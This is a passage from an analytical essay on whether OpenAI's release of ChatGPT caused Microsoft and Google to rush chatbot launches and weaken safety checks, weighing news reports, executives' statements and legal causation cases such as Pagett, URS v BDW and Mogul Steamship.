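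The evidence that ChatGPT made Microsoft check its products less carefully is weaker still. Besides cutting the ethics team, Microsoft released Bing Image Creator in a few test countries that October. Its researchers had warned that the tool could copy living artists' styles and had suggested ways to protect them. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft adopted none of these suggestions, while the company said it had modified the tool in response to the concerns. If Microsoft also tested GPT-4 on the Indian public before ChatGPT came out, and skipped a required approval to do it, then it was already neglecting checks before ChatGPT could have influenced it. However, the reports date that test only to 2022, and it was a limited test rather than a worldwide launch.

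The New York Times reported that ChatGPT's success had made the two companies more willing to take risks. For Microsoft, this is hard to reconcile with what Montgomery said in October. Microsoft was also still examining the chatbot's accuracy in early January, according to Fortune (2023), and Nadella later told Wired that building a "safety harness" around the model had taken a lot of work. Gupta's complaint had been on the forum for almost eleven weeks when Bing chat launched. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that Parakhin claimed there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then admitted that his team had missed some cases. The team may have overlooked the complaint because it was racing to catch up with ChatGPT, or simply because it didn't read the forum.

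### From ChatGPT to Bard

The evidence is much stronger for Google. Google had been holding back its own chatbot, and ChatGPT's success set off the code red. The order of events also helps separate OpenAI's influence from Microsoft's. News of the code red was circulating by 21 December, almost two weeks before The Information reported Microsoft's plans for Bing. Google may have heard rumours about Bing earlier, but the alarm in December was about ChatGPT.

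A code red shows that managers changed their priorities, but not when they would otherwise have launched a chatbot. In October 2025, at Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference, Sundar Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". The chatbot hadn't reached a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product", he said, and there was "a lot of risk" in releasing it at that point. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* has the fullest version of his remarks.

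It isn't clear when Pichai's "few months" begin. If he meant a few months after Bard's launch, then ChatGPT brought Bard forward by a few months. But he had just been talking about OpenAI releasing a chatbot first, so he may have meant a few months after November 2022. In that case, Google would have launched a chatbot at about the same time even without ChatGPT.

Even a clear statement would have limited value as evidence. Pichai, unlike most commentators, knew what Google was planning in 2022. But he was describing a decision that Google never had to make, and companies often delay launches they intend to carry out, especially when the product threatens their main source of revenue. He was also speaking almost three years later, after Google had recovered much of its reputation in AI. Business Chief's *What Does Google CEO Sundar Pichai Really Think of OpenAI?* reports that his host, Marc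 Benioff, had asked how the "absolute leader in AI" reacted when "this little company in San Francisco" took the lead. Saying that Google was a few months from launching is more flattering to the company than saying that it had no intention of doing so.

We should therefore give more weight to the parts of his answer that are less flattering to him. He had little to gain by admitting that the chatbot had "a lot of issues" when ChatGPT came out. Google either fixed these issues in less than four months, while also turning the chatbot into a product, or launched with some of them unfixed. The dangerous advice that employees got from Bard shortly before the launch suggests that Google did not fix them all. This advice and the proposal for a "green lane" through safety reviews make it likely that ChatGPT led Google to accept a lower standard of checking, whether or not it changed the launch date.

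Pichai also suggested how this happened when he said that ChatGPT's launch excited him because "the window had shifted". He seems to have meant that the public would now accept a chatbot with faults, even from Google. If so, ChatGPT gave Google a reason to move faster and also removed a reason for caution, which was concern for its reputation. But people's greater tolerance of false answers did not make it any safer to follow Bard's advice on scuba diving.

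On this evidence, ChatGPT's release was very probably a but-for cause of Bard's launching when and as it did. Google might still have launched a chatbot later without it, because Google had spent years on the technology and somebody else would probably have shown eventually that people wanted to use it.

### From Bing to Bard

Google announced Bard on a Monday, the day before Microsoft unveiled the new Bing, so it could have been responding to the prospect of the unveiling but not to the unveiling itself. The press had been reporting Microsoft's plans for five weeks, and on 1 February Albergotti (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT is about to get even better* that GPT-4 would be in Bing "in the coming weeks". Google employees complained that the company had rushed the Bard announcement to get ahead of Microsoft, according to Fortune (2023). They may not have known why their managers chose that Monday,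 but a one-day gap is hard to explain by chance.

This is good evidence that Microsoft brought forward the announcement of Bard. But Bard couldn't give the public dangerous advice until Google opened it in March, and Pichai had already promised that before the new Bing appeared. By 16 March, five days before Google opened Bard, Microsoft had removed almost all of the wait for the new Bing, which may have added to the pressure. Bing chat's effect on Google's checking is even harder to judge, because its strange conversations were a warning as well as a challenge. If Google capped Bard's conversations because of that warning, Bing chat made Bard a little safer.

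Nadella's remarks are strong evidence that he wanted to provoke Google but very little evidence that he succeeded. In the fuller version of his quote in The News International, he hoped that Google would "come out and show that they can dance", said he wanted people to know who had made it dance, and added, "I think that'll be a great day." He was anticipating a reaction, though he is often quoted as if he had boasted that Microsoft made Google hurry. In the Bloomberg interview, he called the launch "the first day of a new race" and said it was exciting that Google would "have to innovate".

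Pichai has never accepted Nadella's claim that Microsoft made Google dance. In June 2023 he said of the remark, "I think he said it so that you would ask me this question", according to Fortune (2023). In May 2024 he said he was trying not to "play to someone else's dance music", in Bloomberg's *Google’s Sundar Pichai Lays Out His AI Roadmap* (2024). The second comment is more a statement of principle than a denial about a particular decision, and few chief executives would admit to letting a competitor set their timetable. It is also easier for him to credit OpenAI with being first, as he did in 2025, than to concede that a taunt from Microsoft had worked. The one-day gap between the Bard and Bing announcements is better evidence than either man's account.

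Mollman quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who described Microsoft as "forcing Google to abandon their own caution with AI". Marcus said this in disbelief at Gupta's complaint, while recounting a story he had at first taken for a hoax. The code red suggests that Google had begun to abandon its caution before Bing chat was in view.

Still, if Microsoft was the more immediate provocation for some of what Google did, then a second free choice, Nadella's, comes between OpenAI and that part of the result. Whether this helps OpenAI depends on what led Nadella to make it. If Microsoft launched when it did because of ChatGPT, a critic can trace a chain from ChatGPT to Bing to Bard and claim that each response was predictable. But if Microsoft was going to launch at about that time anyway, ChatGPT's release did not set off its choice. Microsoft would then be more like the passer-by in Kaiserman's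 example who happens to relight the fuse, except that OpenAI knew Microsoft well and had given it the means to launch. The evidence about Bing favours the view that Microsoft was going to launch at about that time anyway.

Either way, the point is limited to what Google did because of Microsoft. No choice of Microsoft's came between ChatGPT and the code red.

### Who was the initiator?

So far OpenAI has acted first and the other two companies have responded. But Microsoft helped to pay for OpenAI's work, partly out of fear of Google. In 2019 Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email with the subject line "thoughts on OpenAI", which became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. He wrote that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked into the gaps between Google's ability to train models and Microsoft's, and that Microsoft was "multiple years behind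 the competition". Nadella copied in the chief financial officer and replied that this was "why I want us to do this". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year, as Confino (2024) recounts in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*.

Fear of Google was clearly an important motive, but it may not have been the only one, since the email is heavily redacted and Scott was impressed by OpenAI's ambition as well as Google's. Fear of Google had also helped OpenAI get started. According to Zvi's summary of the New Yorker article, Sam Altman persuaded Elon Musk to contribute by arguing that Google should not be the company to develop AI. Google's researchers also invented the transformer, the design GPT models are based on. By the but-for test, Google was a cause of ChatGPT and therefore of Google's code red.

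This history does little to excuse OpenAI, even if it could be used to call Google the initiator. Suppose Ana started selling soup only because Ben's pies had been taking her customers. Ben would have started their rivalry, but we still wouldn't know whether Ana was wrong to sell the soup or whether Ben was wrong to leave his mushrooms unchecked. Google wasn't careless in being good at research, and nothing it did before 2019 gave other companies a reason to rush out a chatbot in early 2023.

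Whether OpenAI was the initiator depends on which result we want to explain. It initiated Google's scramble in December 2022, but Microsoft has a better claim to have initiated Bard's early announcement. OpenAI is a poor fit as the initiator of Bing chat, at least if the act in question is releasing ChatGPT. Microsoft had wanted a larger share of the search market since long before ChatGPT, and it told investors that each percentage point it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue. From the summer of 2022, it had a model that might help it gain that share.

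## Did Microsoft and Google choose freely?

OpenAI didn't threaten Microsoft or Google, but people can feel they have no choice even when nobody threatens them. If ChatGPT endangered Google's main business, Google's executives could say they had to launch Bard. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, only a free choice relieves the initiator of blame, so a better excuse for Google strengthens the case against OpenAI.

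Hart and Honoré thought a choice could be less than voluntary because of danger to oneself, a threat to one's property or livelihood, or a legal or moral duty. Summers notes that they also mentioned "the influence of panic". He adds that, as of 2018, psychologists had run no experiments on choices made under such pressures. So there is less evidence that Hart and Honoré's view of pressure matches common sense than there is for their requirement that a choice be informed. We have to ask why we excuse people under pressure and whether the same reasons apply to a company.

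### Danger, livelihood and duty

We excuse people who act in danger because we can't reasonably expect them to accept injury or death. In *Pagett*, police officers fired back at a gunman and killed his hostage. The Court of Appeal held that a reasonable act of self-preservation is not an intervening act, as LawTeacher's *R v Pagett* explains. A company can fail, but nobody at Google was in physical danger.

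A threat to livelihood fits Google better. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Timnit Gebru, who once helped lead Google's ethical AI team, thought the company had been slow to release its AI because it lacked a business reason to risk its reputation. After ChatGPT, she said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, Google's leaders might see "a threat to their core business, so maybe they should take a risk". *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that one of Google's AI teams was told in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT".

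The threat to Google was neither certain nor immediate. Dexter Thillien, an analyst whom O'Brien quotes, thought ChatGPT's answers were too inaccurate, outdated and expensive to produce to put Google's search business at serious risk. By April 2023 Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing on its devices, which suggests the danger was greater than Thillien believed. But Alphabet had more than $100 billion in cash and investments it could easily sell, so it could have survived a bad year.

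Investors may have added to the pressure, though their clearest reaction is hard to interpret. Alphabet's shares fell after Bard's mistake about the telescope, and executives could have concluded either that shareholders wanted a better chatbot quickly or that they disliked sloppy work. Unhappy investors could sell their shares but couldn't replace the board, because Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a majority of the votes.

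Competitors threaten each other's livelihoods all the time, so if such a threat made a choice unfree, few business decisions would be free. Ben, the soup seller, was losing customers, and we still think he chose to sell unchecked mushrooms. OpenAI could use the same excuse, since Google was a threat to it from the start. Each company could then blame the one before it, and none would be responsible. A threat to livelihood should excuse a company only if the threat is severe and the company has no decent way to meet it.

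Microsoft can hardly use the excuse, because it would have lost very little by leaving Bing alone. It stood to gain a great deal by taking search users from Google, but missing a chance to grow doesn't threaten anyone's livelihood.

The law did not oblige Google's directors to defend the search business. Directors owe duties to their company, but American courts leave such decisions largely to them. Under the business judgment rule, a court generally won't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Google's parent, Alphabet, is a Delaware company, and in *Paramount v. Time*, a 1989 takeover case, Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors need not abandon a considered long-term plan for a short-term gain to shareholders. A board that kept Bard in testing until the autumn would have been well within its rights.

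Executives might also claim a moral duty to their employees. Google announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, so its staff had reason to worry about the company's future. But Google had moral duties to its users too. In 2018 Pichai published seven principles for Google's work on AI, including that its tools should be "built and tested for safety", as Fox Business recounts. That public promise gave Google a moral reason to wait that was at least as strong as its reason to hurry.

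### A developer's repairs

The UK Supreme Court recently considered whether legal and reputational pressure can make a company's spending less than voluntary. In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which spread quickly because of unsafe cladding, killed 72 people. Property developers began inspecting other tall buildings, and in late 2019 one of the largest, BDW, found structural defects, some of them dangerous, in two developments it had built and sold. The engineering firm URS had designed the structures. BDW repaired the buildings in 2020 and 2021, although it no longer owned them, no resident had made a claim, and the time limit for claiming the cost of repairs had passed. It sued URS for the money.

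URS argued that BDW couldn't recover the cost of the repairs because it had paid for them voluntarily. All seven judges rejected this argument in May 2025. Hamblen and Burrows (2025), in the main judgment in *URS Corporation Ltd (Appellant) v BDW Trading Ltd (Respondent)*, found no rule of law that a voluntary payment is always the payer's own responsibility, and four other judges agreed with them. A trial would have to settle whether BDW's choice had broken the causal connection, because that depended on the facts.

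They then said there was a strong case that BDW hadn't acted voluntarily anyway, because it had "no realistic alternative". If it had done nothing, residents might have been hurt or killed, and BDW might have been liable to them. It was also still legally liable for the repairs, even though the residents could no longer enforce that liability. Doing nothing would have damaged its reputation, and it was under moral pressure to protect the residents.

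These remarks were not necessary to the decision, because the judges had already rejected the rule URS relied on. Hamblen and Burrows also relied on all three features together. They accepted that there might have been commercial or reputational pressure in older cases where the company that paid had lost. In one of those cases, Esso had joined a scheme to compensate victims of oil spills for what a judge called "sound policy and commercial reasons". The judge still described Esso's payments as voluntary, though the court had other grounds for ruling against the company.

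Lord Leggatt, writing separately in the same case, gave commercial pressure more weight. He denied that a payment is voluntary just because the law doesn't require it, since an injured person has no legal duty to pay for medical care either. His test was how we could reasonably expect someone in that position to act. One of his examples was a 1932 case in which a criminal tricked a printing firm into handing over Portuguese banknotes. Portugal's central bank exchanged the notes for good ones, though the law didn't require it to. The printers had to bear the cost, because the bank had compelling commercial reasons to protect its reputation and public confidence in the currency.

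Part of this reasoning applies to Google. A company can be under enough pressure to have an excuse even if nobody threatens it and the law leaves it free to refuse. But much of the pressure on BDW came from the danger to residents, which its repairs removed. Google was under pressure to do something that put people at risk, and it would be perverse to use a case about making buildings safe to excuse launching a chatbot that its own reviewers thought unsafe. URS also had a duty to BDW to design the buildings carefully, whereas OpenAI had no duty to Google to keep its chatbot off the market.

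Leggatt's test makes it hard to use Google's excuse against OpenAI. If Google did what we could reasonably expect of a company in its position, its choice was less than voluntary, but it also did little wrong, so there is less to blame anyone for. If Google behaved worse than that, its choice was voluntary. The case against OpenAI would be strongest if a reasonable response to ChatGPT had still hurt somebody, as the police officers' reasonable response did in *Pagett*. Even then, a critic would have to show that releasing ChatGPT was wrong, as taking a hostage obviously is.

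Pressure can also wear off. Leggatt discussed the buyers of a bookshop whose seller had lied to them about its profits. After discovering the truth, they turned down an offer for the shop, which later fell in value. They could recover their losses up to the time of the offer but not after it, because keeping the shop was "their choice, freely made". The shock of ChatGPT's success may explain what Google did in December 2022, but it explains less about a decision Google made the following March, after more than three months to think and a good deal of advice from its own staff.

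### What Google and Microsoft knew

After ChatGPT's release, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, met research and safety executives on the company's senior Advanced Technology Review Council. He told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, described the meeting to her staff in a recording that Communications Today quotes. By her account, Walker's message was "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives replied that they would maintain safety standards. We can't tell from a second-hand account whether Walker wanted to hear their concerns or to get them out of the way. But the fact that the council met suggests that Google was deliberating rather than acting in a panic.

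Google also decided that December to accept more risk. Its leaders reasoned that the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an "experiment", employees told Bloomberg in the report that Insurance Journal carried. Google scores products on how ready they are for release, and Gennai told her group that it might have to accept lower scores in some categories. A score of 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for "fairness" (Google's term for reducing bias), instead of 99, but engineers still had to reach 100 for child safety. Adjusting standards category by category involves weighing risks, even if it is done badly.

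In February an employee wrote to colleagues, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted their assessment of Bard and recommended against releasing it. According to people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She told the New York Times that reviewers weren't supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the list. She told Bloomberg that she had then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

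If Gennai is right, the decision was more deliberate than her critics suggest, because a group of senior people considered a list of risks and approved the launch. The decision may also have been less informed, since we don't know whether the group learned what the two reviewers had recommended. But Google can't claim ignorance of a warning that one of its managers removed. Otherwise, any company could escape responsibility by editing its files. We can't blame individual executives for ignoring a recommendation they never heard about, but if Pichai was one of them, we could blame him for running a company in which such advice went missing.

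Microsoft received its warnings earlier. In documents they wrote in 2022, its ethicists and other employees worried that the technology would make people worse at critical thinking and undermine the facts that modern society depends on. Some also argued that a search engine was an especially bad place for a chatbot that got things wrong. Ethics experts working on the chatbot asked what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems and got no answer, according to three people involved. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that key people did have access to the data, and that linking the chatbot to Bing's search results had made it more accurate. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft as well. Microsoft could also have learned from its own chatbot Tay, which it withdrew in less than a day in 2016 after users provoked it into making racist remarks.

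In a March 2023 email, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace argued for speed, calling it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later". He wrote that the first company to introduce a product in a new field wins in the long run, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. Schillace sent the email after Bing chat had launched, so it doesn't explain the timing of the launch. But it suggests that at least one executive saw hurrying as a strategy, not as something OpenAI had forced on the company. His argument is poor on safety, because fixing a chatbot later doesn't help someone who has already followed its advice.

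### Could Google have waited?

Google had already waited for years. In 2020 its leaders turned down a proposal to release an early chatbot called Meena, even in a limited form. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who worked on Meena and its successor, LaMDA, kept asking for a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked them to stay but wouldn't promise a release, and in late 2021 they left to found Character Technologies, the company that a bereaved mother later sued in *Garcia*. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 and again decided against it, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom it fired after he claimed that the chatbot was sentient. That November, about four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Google's vice president of research, Zoubin Ghahramani, said in an interview that O'Brien later quoted that it would not be "responsible" for Google to let people mass-produce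 text with such tools "without any controls".

Google could resist pressure from its own researchers, though it lost some of them. But until November 2022, waiting didn't mean leaving the market to a competitor with a million users. Anthropic's restraint in 2022 is limited evidence for the same reason. It held Claude back when nobody else had a popular chatbot, and released it in March 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular. It was also a young company with no advertising business to protect. Its example shows that a company could choose not to go first, but Google's decision was how quickly to follow.

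Lemoine gives a little evidence about the period after ChatGPT's release. He said Google had planned a full public release of LaMDA at the end of 2022, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in late January 2023 that this still hadn't happened. If he was right, Google let its own date pass even though ChatGPT was already on the market. But Lemoine had lost his job in the summer of 2022 and may not have known about later plans.

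Pichai suggested that Google did not need to be first. In a February 2023 email to employees, he wrote that some of the company's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned users' trust over time. He may have been trying to raise spirits after Bard's embarrassing debut, but the claim was true, since Google's search engine came after several others. It was also almost the opposite of what Schillace believed.

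Meta faced some of the same pressure, including memos from employees asking for faster approval. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that its chatbot, Blenderbot, was boring "because it was made safe". Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta had withdrawn a science tool called Galactica after three days of criticism. It didn't release a general AI assistant to the public until September 2023. Meta could wait more safely because people don't visit Facebook mainly to look things up, so its example doesn't settle whether Google could have waited too. But impatient employees and a rival's success evidently don't force a company to launch.

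In 2026 several people at leading AI companies claimed that no company can safely slow down alone. That September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everybody. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly argued against slowing down at all, since China wouldn't. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

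Anthropic's delay shows that a company can slow down, but this doesn't refute the claim. People who make the claim mean that slowing down alone would achieve little, or would give the lead to somebody less careful. The forecasters' estimate suggests they may be right that one company's delay achieves little.

Neither the claim nor the delay shows whether Google could have waited in 2023. The leaders feared systems that people might lose control of, and Anthropic delayed training a model, not launching a product. Anthropic was also near the front of the field, whereas Google appeared to be falling behind in early 2023. The dangers also differ. If several companies are building something that could harm everyone, one company's restraint may protect nobody. But keeping Bard in testing for longer would have spared people its mistakes in the meantime, whatever Microsoft and OpenAI did.

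### Launching early and checking less

ChatGPT's success gave Google a reason to release a chatbot soon, but it is less clear that it gave Google a reason to lower its standards. The two pressures are connected because testing takes time. If Schillace was right that a few weeks can decide who wins, every extra week of testing raises the risk of losing.

Yet both companies cut jobs that might have helped them check faster, which is strange if they were short of time for checking. Google laid off at least three members of its responsible AI team in January 2023, including the head of governance and programs. Microsoft had already broken up most of its ethics and society team, and it laid off the rest in March, although Crampton said that hundreds of its employees still worked on ethics.

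Google also reviewed Bard before launching it, but went ahead against its reviewers' advice. Fixing the problems they had found might have taken months, so the pressure to launch partly explains Google's decision. But Google had options between launching in March and waiting for months. It could have made Bard refuse questions where a mistake might kill somebody, such as how to land a plane. Meta had already designed Blenderbot to change the subject when users asked about religion. This made Blenderbot duller, but a duller Bard would have been better than one that gave dangerous advice about scuba diving.

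Google's readiness scores are the clearest evidence that it had a choice about its standards. It kept its child-safety requirement at 100 per cent but was prepared to relax the one for fairness. Either requirement could have delayed a launch, and ChatGPT put the same pressure on both. Competition may explain why Google wanted to relax a requirement, but its managers decided which one to relax and by how much.

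Some employees thought that Google had done enough checking and that Bard was safer than its competitors. If they were right, Google needed less of an excuse. Otherwise, the pressure from ChatGPT is a fair excuse for wanting to launch that spring, but a poor one for removing the reviewers' recommendation. That pressure can't even explain most of Microsoft's cuts to its ethics team, because those cuts came before ChatGPT's release.

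## Could OpenAI foresee the rush, and was that a reason not to launch?

If ChatGPT's release was a provocation, OpenAI is to blame for the rush only if a reasonable company in its place would have expected rivals to respond as they did. The expectations of OpenAI's staff are evidence about this, but they don't settle it, because people sometimes fail to foresee what they should have foreseen.

Whether OpenAI could foresee the rush also depends on which response we mean. OpenAI might have foreseen that rivals would respond to ChatGPT somehow, that they would respond within weeks, or that they would cut back on checking to do so. Critics who say Google's reaction was obvious usually mean only that some response was predictable, but they blame OpenAI for the reduced checking.

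Any company could have foreseen that rivals would respond somehow. Some OpenAI executives already feared that another company would upstage them by launching a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose that Picciano (2023) reposted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* But such a general prediction is hardly a reason not to launch, because every good product prompts a response, and the response may be a better or safer product.

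A response within weeks was harder to foresee, because it depended on how popular ChatGPT would be. It was also a better reason for OpenAI to hesitate, since people who hurry make more mistakes, although they can hurry without checking less.

The best reason not to launch was that rivals might respond by checking their own chatbots less, which would endanger the public. That response was also the hardest for outsiders to predict, because Google had refused for years to release its own chatbots. A critic can answer that Google had lost little by being cautious while nobody else had a popular chatbot, and that OpenAI could have worked this out.

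Although some of OpenAI's staff worried that ChatGPT wasn't ready, Sam Altman went ahead with the launch, partly in the hope of beating a competitor to market, according to an Atlantic article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. His own decision also gave him some reason to expect that other executives would override their staff's worries because of competition.

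### OpenAI's forecasts about racing

OpenAI wrote about this danger in March 2023, in the "Acceleration" section of its *GPT-4 System Card*. It was concerned about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", the spread of bad norms, and faster AI development. It called these dangers "acceleration risk" and gave them as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. Critics say ChatGPT caused a very similar decline in safety standards at Google.

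OpenAI also recruited forecasters, judging their expertise by their records in forecasting competitions. It asked them how changes to GPT-4's launch, such as its timing, its publicity or the way OpenAI sold access, might affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI described the method as experimental and published no figures, so we can't tell how much racing the forecasters thought a delay would prevent. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the further delay.

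This is weaker evidence about November 2022 than it may seem. When OpenAI published the card, Microsoft had already launched Bing chat and Google had already announced Bard, so anyone could see that companies were racing. Seeing the rush then doesn't show that OpenAI should have foreseen it. The forecasts were also about GPT-4, a new and much stronger model, whereas developers had been using the model behind ChatGPT for months before ChatGPT launched.

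But OpenAI had worried about races in general long before ChatGPT. Its 2018 Charter warned of a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and the system card cites a 2013 paper on AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. OpenAI had also been working on GPT-4 and its launch plan since early August 2022. If it took so long partly because it feared a race, then it was probably holding back GPT-4 partly for that reason when it released ChatGPT in November. We have only OpenAI's word for this motive, and the account flatters the company. But OpenAI can't easily take credit for that caution and also say that it had no reason to think about races at the time.

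OpenAI added that "recent deployments" had taught it that quiet publicity does only so much to reduce acceleration, especially when a product makes new capabilities accessible. It didn't name the deployments, but ChatGPT fits the description very well, since OpenAI launched it quietly and anyone could use it. If OpenAI learned this lesson from ChatGPT, it didn't know in November that a quiet launch could set off a race, which helps its defence. But OpenAI may have kept the launch quiet partly to avoid a race. In that case, it took a precaution that failed, and it can't say that the danger had never occurred to it. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly because it didn't expect the product to attract much interest.

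The card does show that OpenAI knew how to investigate the danger. It could have asked forecasters similar questions about ChatGPT, but the card mentions no such exercise, and there was little time for one. In mid-November, an executive told staff that they had two weeks to release a chatbot. Failing to ask how rivals might respond was a fault, but not a serious one if forecasters would have expected rivals to barely notice.

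### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

OpenAI seems to have expected a modest reception. According to a Forbes article that Willison (2025) quotes, Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. They returned to it in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion set off a boom in AI products. "None of us were that enamored by it," OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes. Meta's Blenderbot had flopped a few months earlier, and some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. OpenAI told its staff not to present the release as a product launch, and Altman announced it on Twitter as an "early demo" with "a lot of limitations".

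Most of these people spoke after ChatGPT's success, when their surprise made a good story and a good excuse. The employees' betting pool is better evidence because they guessed beforehand, and even the highest guess was far too low. ChatGPT also had frequent outages in its first two months because OpenAI ran short of processing power, which suggests the company hadn't prepared for anything like the 30 million users it had by February.

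OpenAI had some signs of what was coming. One of ChatGPT's developers recalled to The Verge (2024) that about 10 per cent of the users in a test before the launch tried it every day. Two of the testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. John Schulman, who made the final decision to launch, told MIT Technology Review that he had expected the chatbot to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public. The executives' fear that a rival would upstage them also suggests they thought at least some people wanted a chatbot.

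Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI had always known "abstractly" that a tipping point would come, but was surprised that it was ChatGPT. This is believable, and it limits what we can blame OpenAI for. Someone who knows only that one of the next twenty releases will start a race has reason to be a little careful with all of them, but not to treat each as if it were the one that will.

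The team only later came to see the test results as a sign of ChatGPT's staying power, and it is easy to make too much of them now. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If 10 per cent of the testers used the chatbot every day, 90 per cent didn't. The test also showed how much people liked ChatGPT after OpenAI invited them to try it, not how many would sign up uninvited.

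Suppose that in November OpenAI could reasonably have given ChatGPT a 5 per cent chance of enormous success. Suppose also that there was an 80 per cent chance that Google would hurry if ChatGPT succeeded, and a 50 per cent chance that it would check less if it hurried. The chance that ChatGPT's success would lead Google to launch carelessly was then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2 per cent. Somebody who already knows that ChatGPT succeeded will be tempted to leave out the first number and get 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much more predictable the rush looks once we know that people loved ChatGPT, which is what OpenAI had most reason to doubt.

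A 2 per cent chance of a serious harm can still justify a precaution that imposes little burden, because the likelihood of a harm has to be weighed together with its gravity, as Mosk did in *Weirum*. A waitlist, for example, would have limited the number of users and made ChatGPT's early success less alarming to Google. But it would also have limited what OpenAI could learn from the public, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to ration something it expected few people to want.

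OpenAI's low expectations might have been careless. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the staff spent so much time with these models that they forgot how surprising the models could be to other people. A reasonable company would try to correct for this. But OpenAI had shown the chatbot to people outside the company, and outsiders had been using the underlying model for months without setting off a rush. Most careful companies would probably have expected a moderate success too.

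OpenAI could foresee much more in December, once it knew how popular ChatGPT was and news of Google's code red was circulating. Altman tried to reduce the excitement. When Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth. But when people familiar with his views described his worries to Roose, they cited a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations, not careless competitors.

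By the time OpenAI best understood the danger, it could no longer prevent most of the rush. Google already knew how many people wanted a chatbot, and closing ChatGPT would not have changed that. OpenAI had the forecasters' predictions when it released GPT-4 in March, but Google had already promised to open Bard and did so a week later.

### Competing without doing wrong

A launch isn't wrong just because the company could foresee how others would respond. If releasing ChatGPT was permissible, OpenAI isn't to blame for the rush, whether or not Microsoft and Google chose freely. This defence would be much simpler than Hart and Honoré's rule that later free choices cut off blame, because it would depend only on what OpenAI did.

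The obvious defence is that companies may compete even when they know that somebody will suffer for it. The House of Lords took this view in *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co* (decided in December 1891, officially reported in 1892). An association of shipowners tried to keep the independent Mogul line out of their trade by sending extra ships to the port where Mogul was looking for cargo and cutting their rates so far that Mogul could not make a profit (LawTeacher, *Mogul Steamship Co v McGregor*, 2019). They also threatened to dismiss any agent who loaded Mogul's ships. Mogul sued for conspiracy and lost, because the shipowners had used lawful means and their agreement gave Mogul no right to sue.

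The association's conduct was much harsher than OpenAI's because the association meant to drive a particular competitor away. The Spectator wrote that month that the case was about shipowners combining to secure a monopoly. OpenAI offered ChatGPT free while paying a few cents for each conversation, which is a little like carrying cargo at a loss, but it threatened nobody and wasn't part of a cartel. It seems strange to condemn OpenAI for accidentally alarming Google if the law allowed the association to ruin Mogul deliberately.

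Yet *Mogul* is a poor guide to blame in one respect, because it shows only what the law of the time permitted. Many of us would think the association behaved badly, and modern British competition law would forbid such an agreement. We can accept the principle that taking a competitor's customers does not wrong the competitor without approving of everything the shipowners did.

The more important difference is that the harm in *Mogul* fell on the competitor, whereas Bard endangered members of the public. Google could not complain that ChatGPT threatened its search business, any more than Mogul could complain of low rates. But suppose Mogul had tried to match the association's rates by skipping repairs, and one of its ships had sunk with its crew. The sailors' families would have had a complaint that the House of Lords did not have to consider.

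Most of us would blame Mogul's managers for the sinking. We might also blame the association if it had known that Mogul was cutting repairs and had kept its rates low anyway, just to drive Mogul out. We would be much less inclined to blame it if it had cut its rates because it had found a cheaper way to run ships, and had no particular reason to think that Mogul would send out unsafe ones. The association's knowledge and its reason for cutting rates both matter, because people gain from cheaper shipping and would lose a lot if every efficient company had to avoid tempting its least careful rival to skip repairs.

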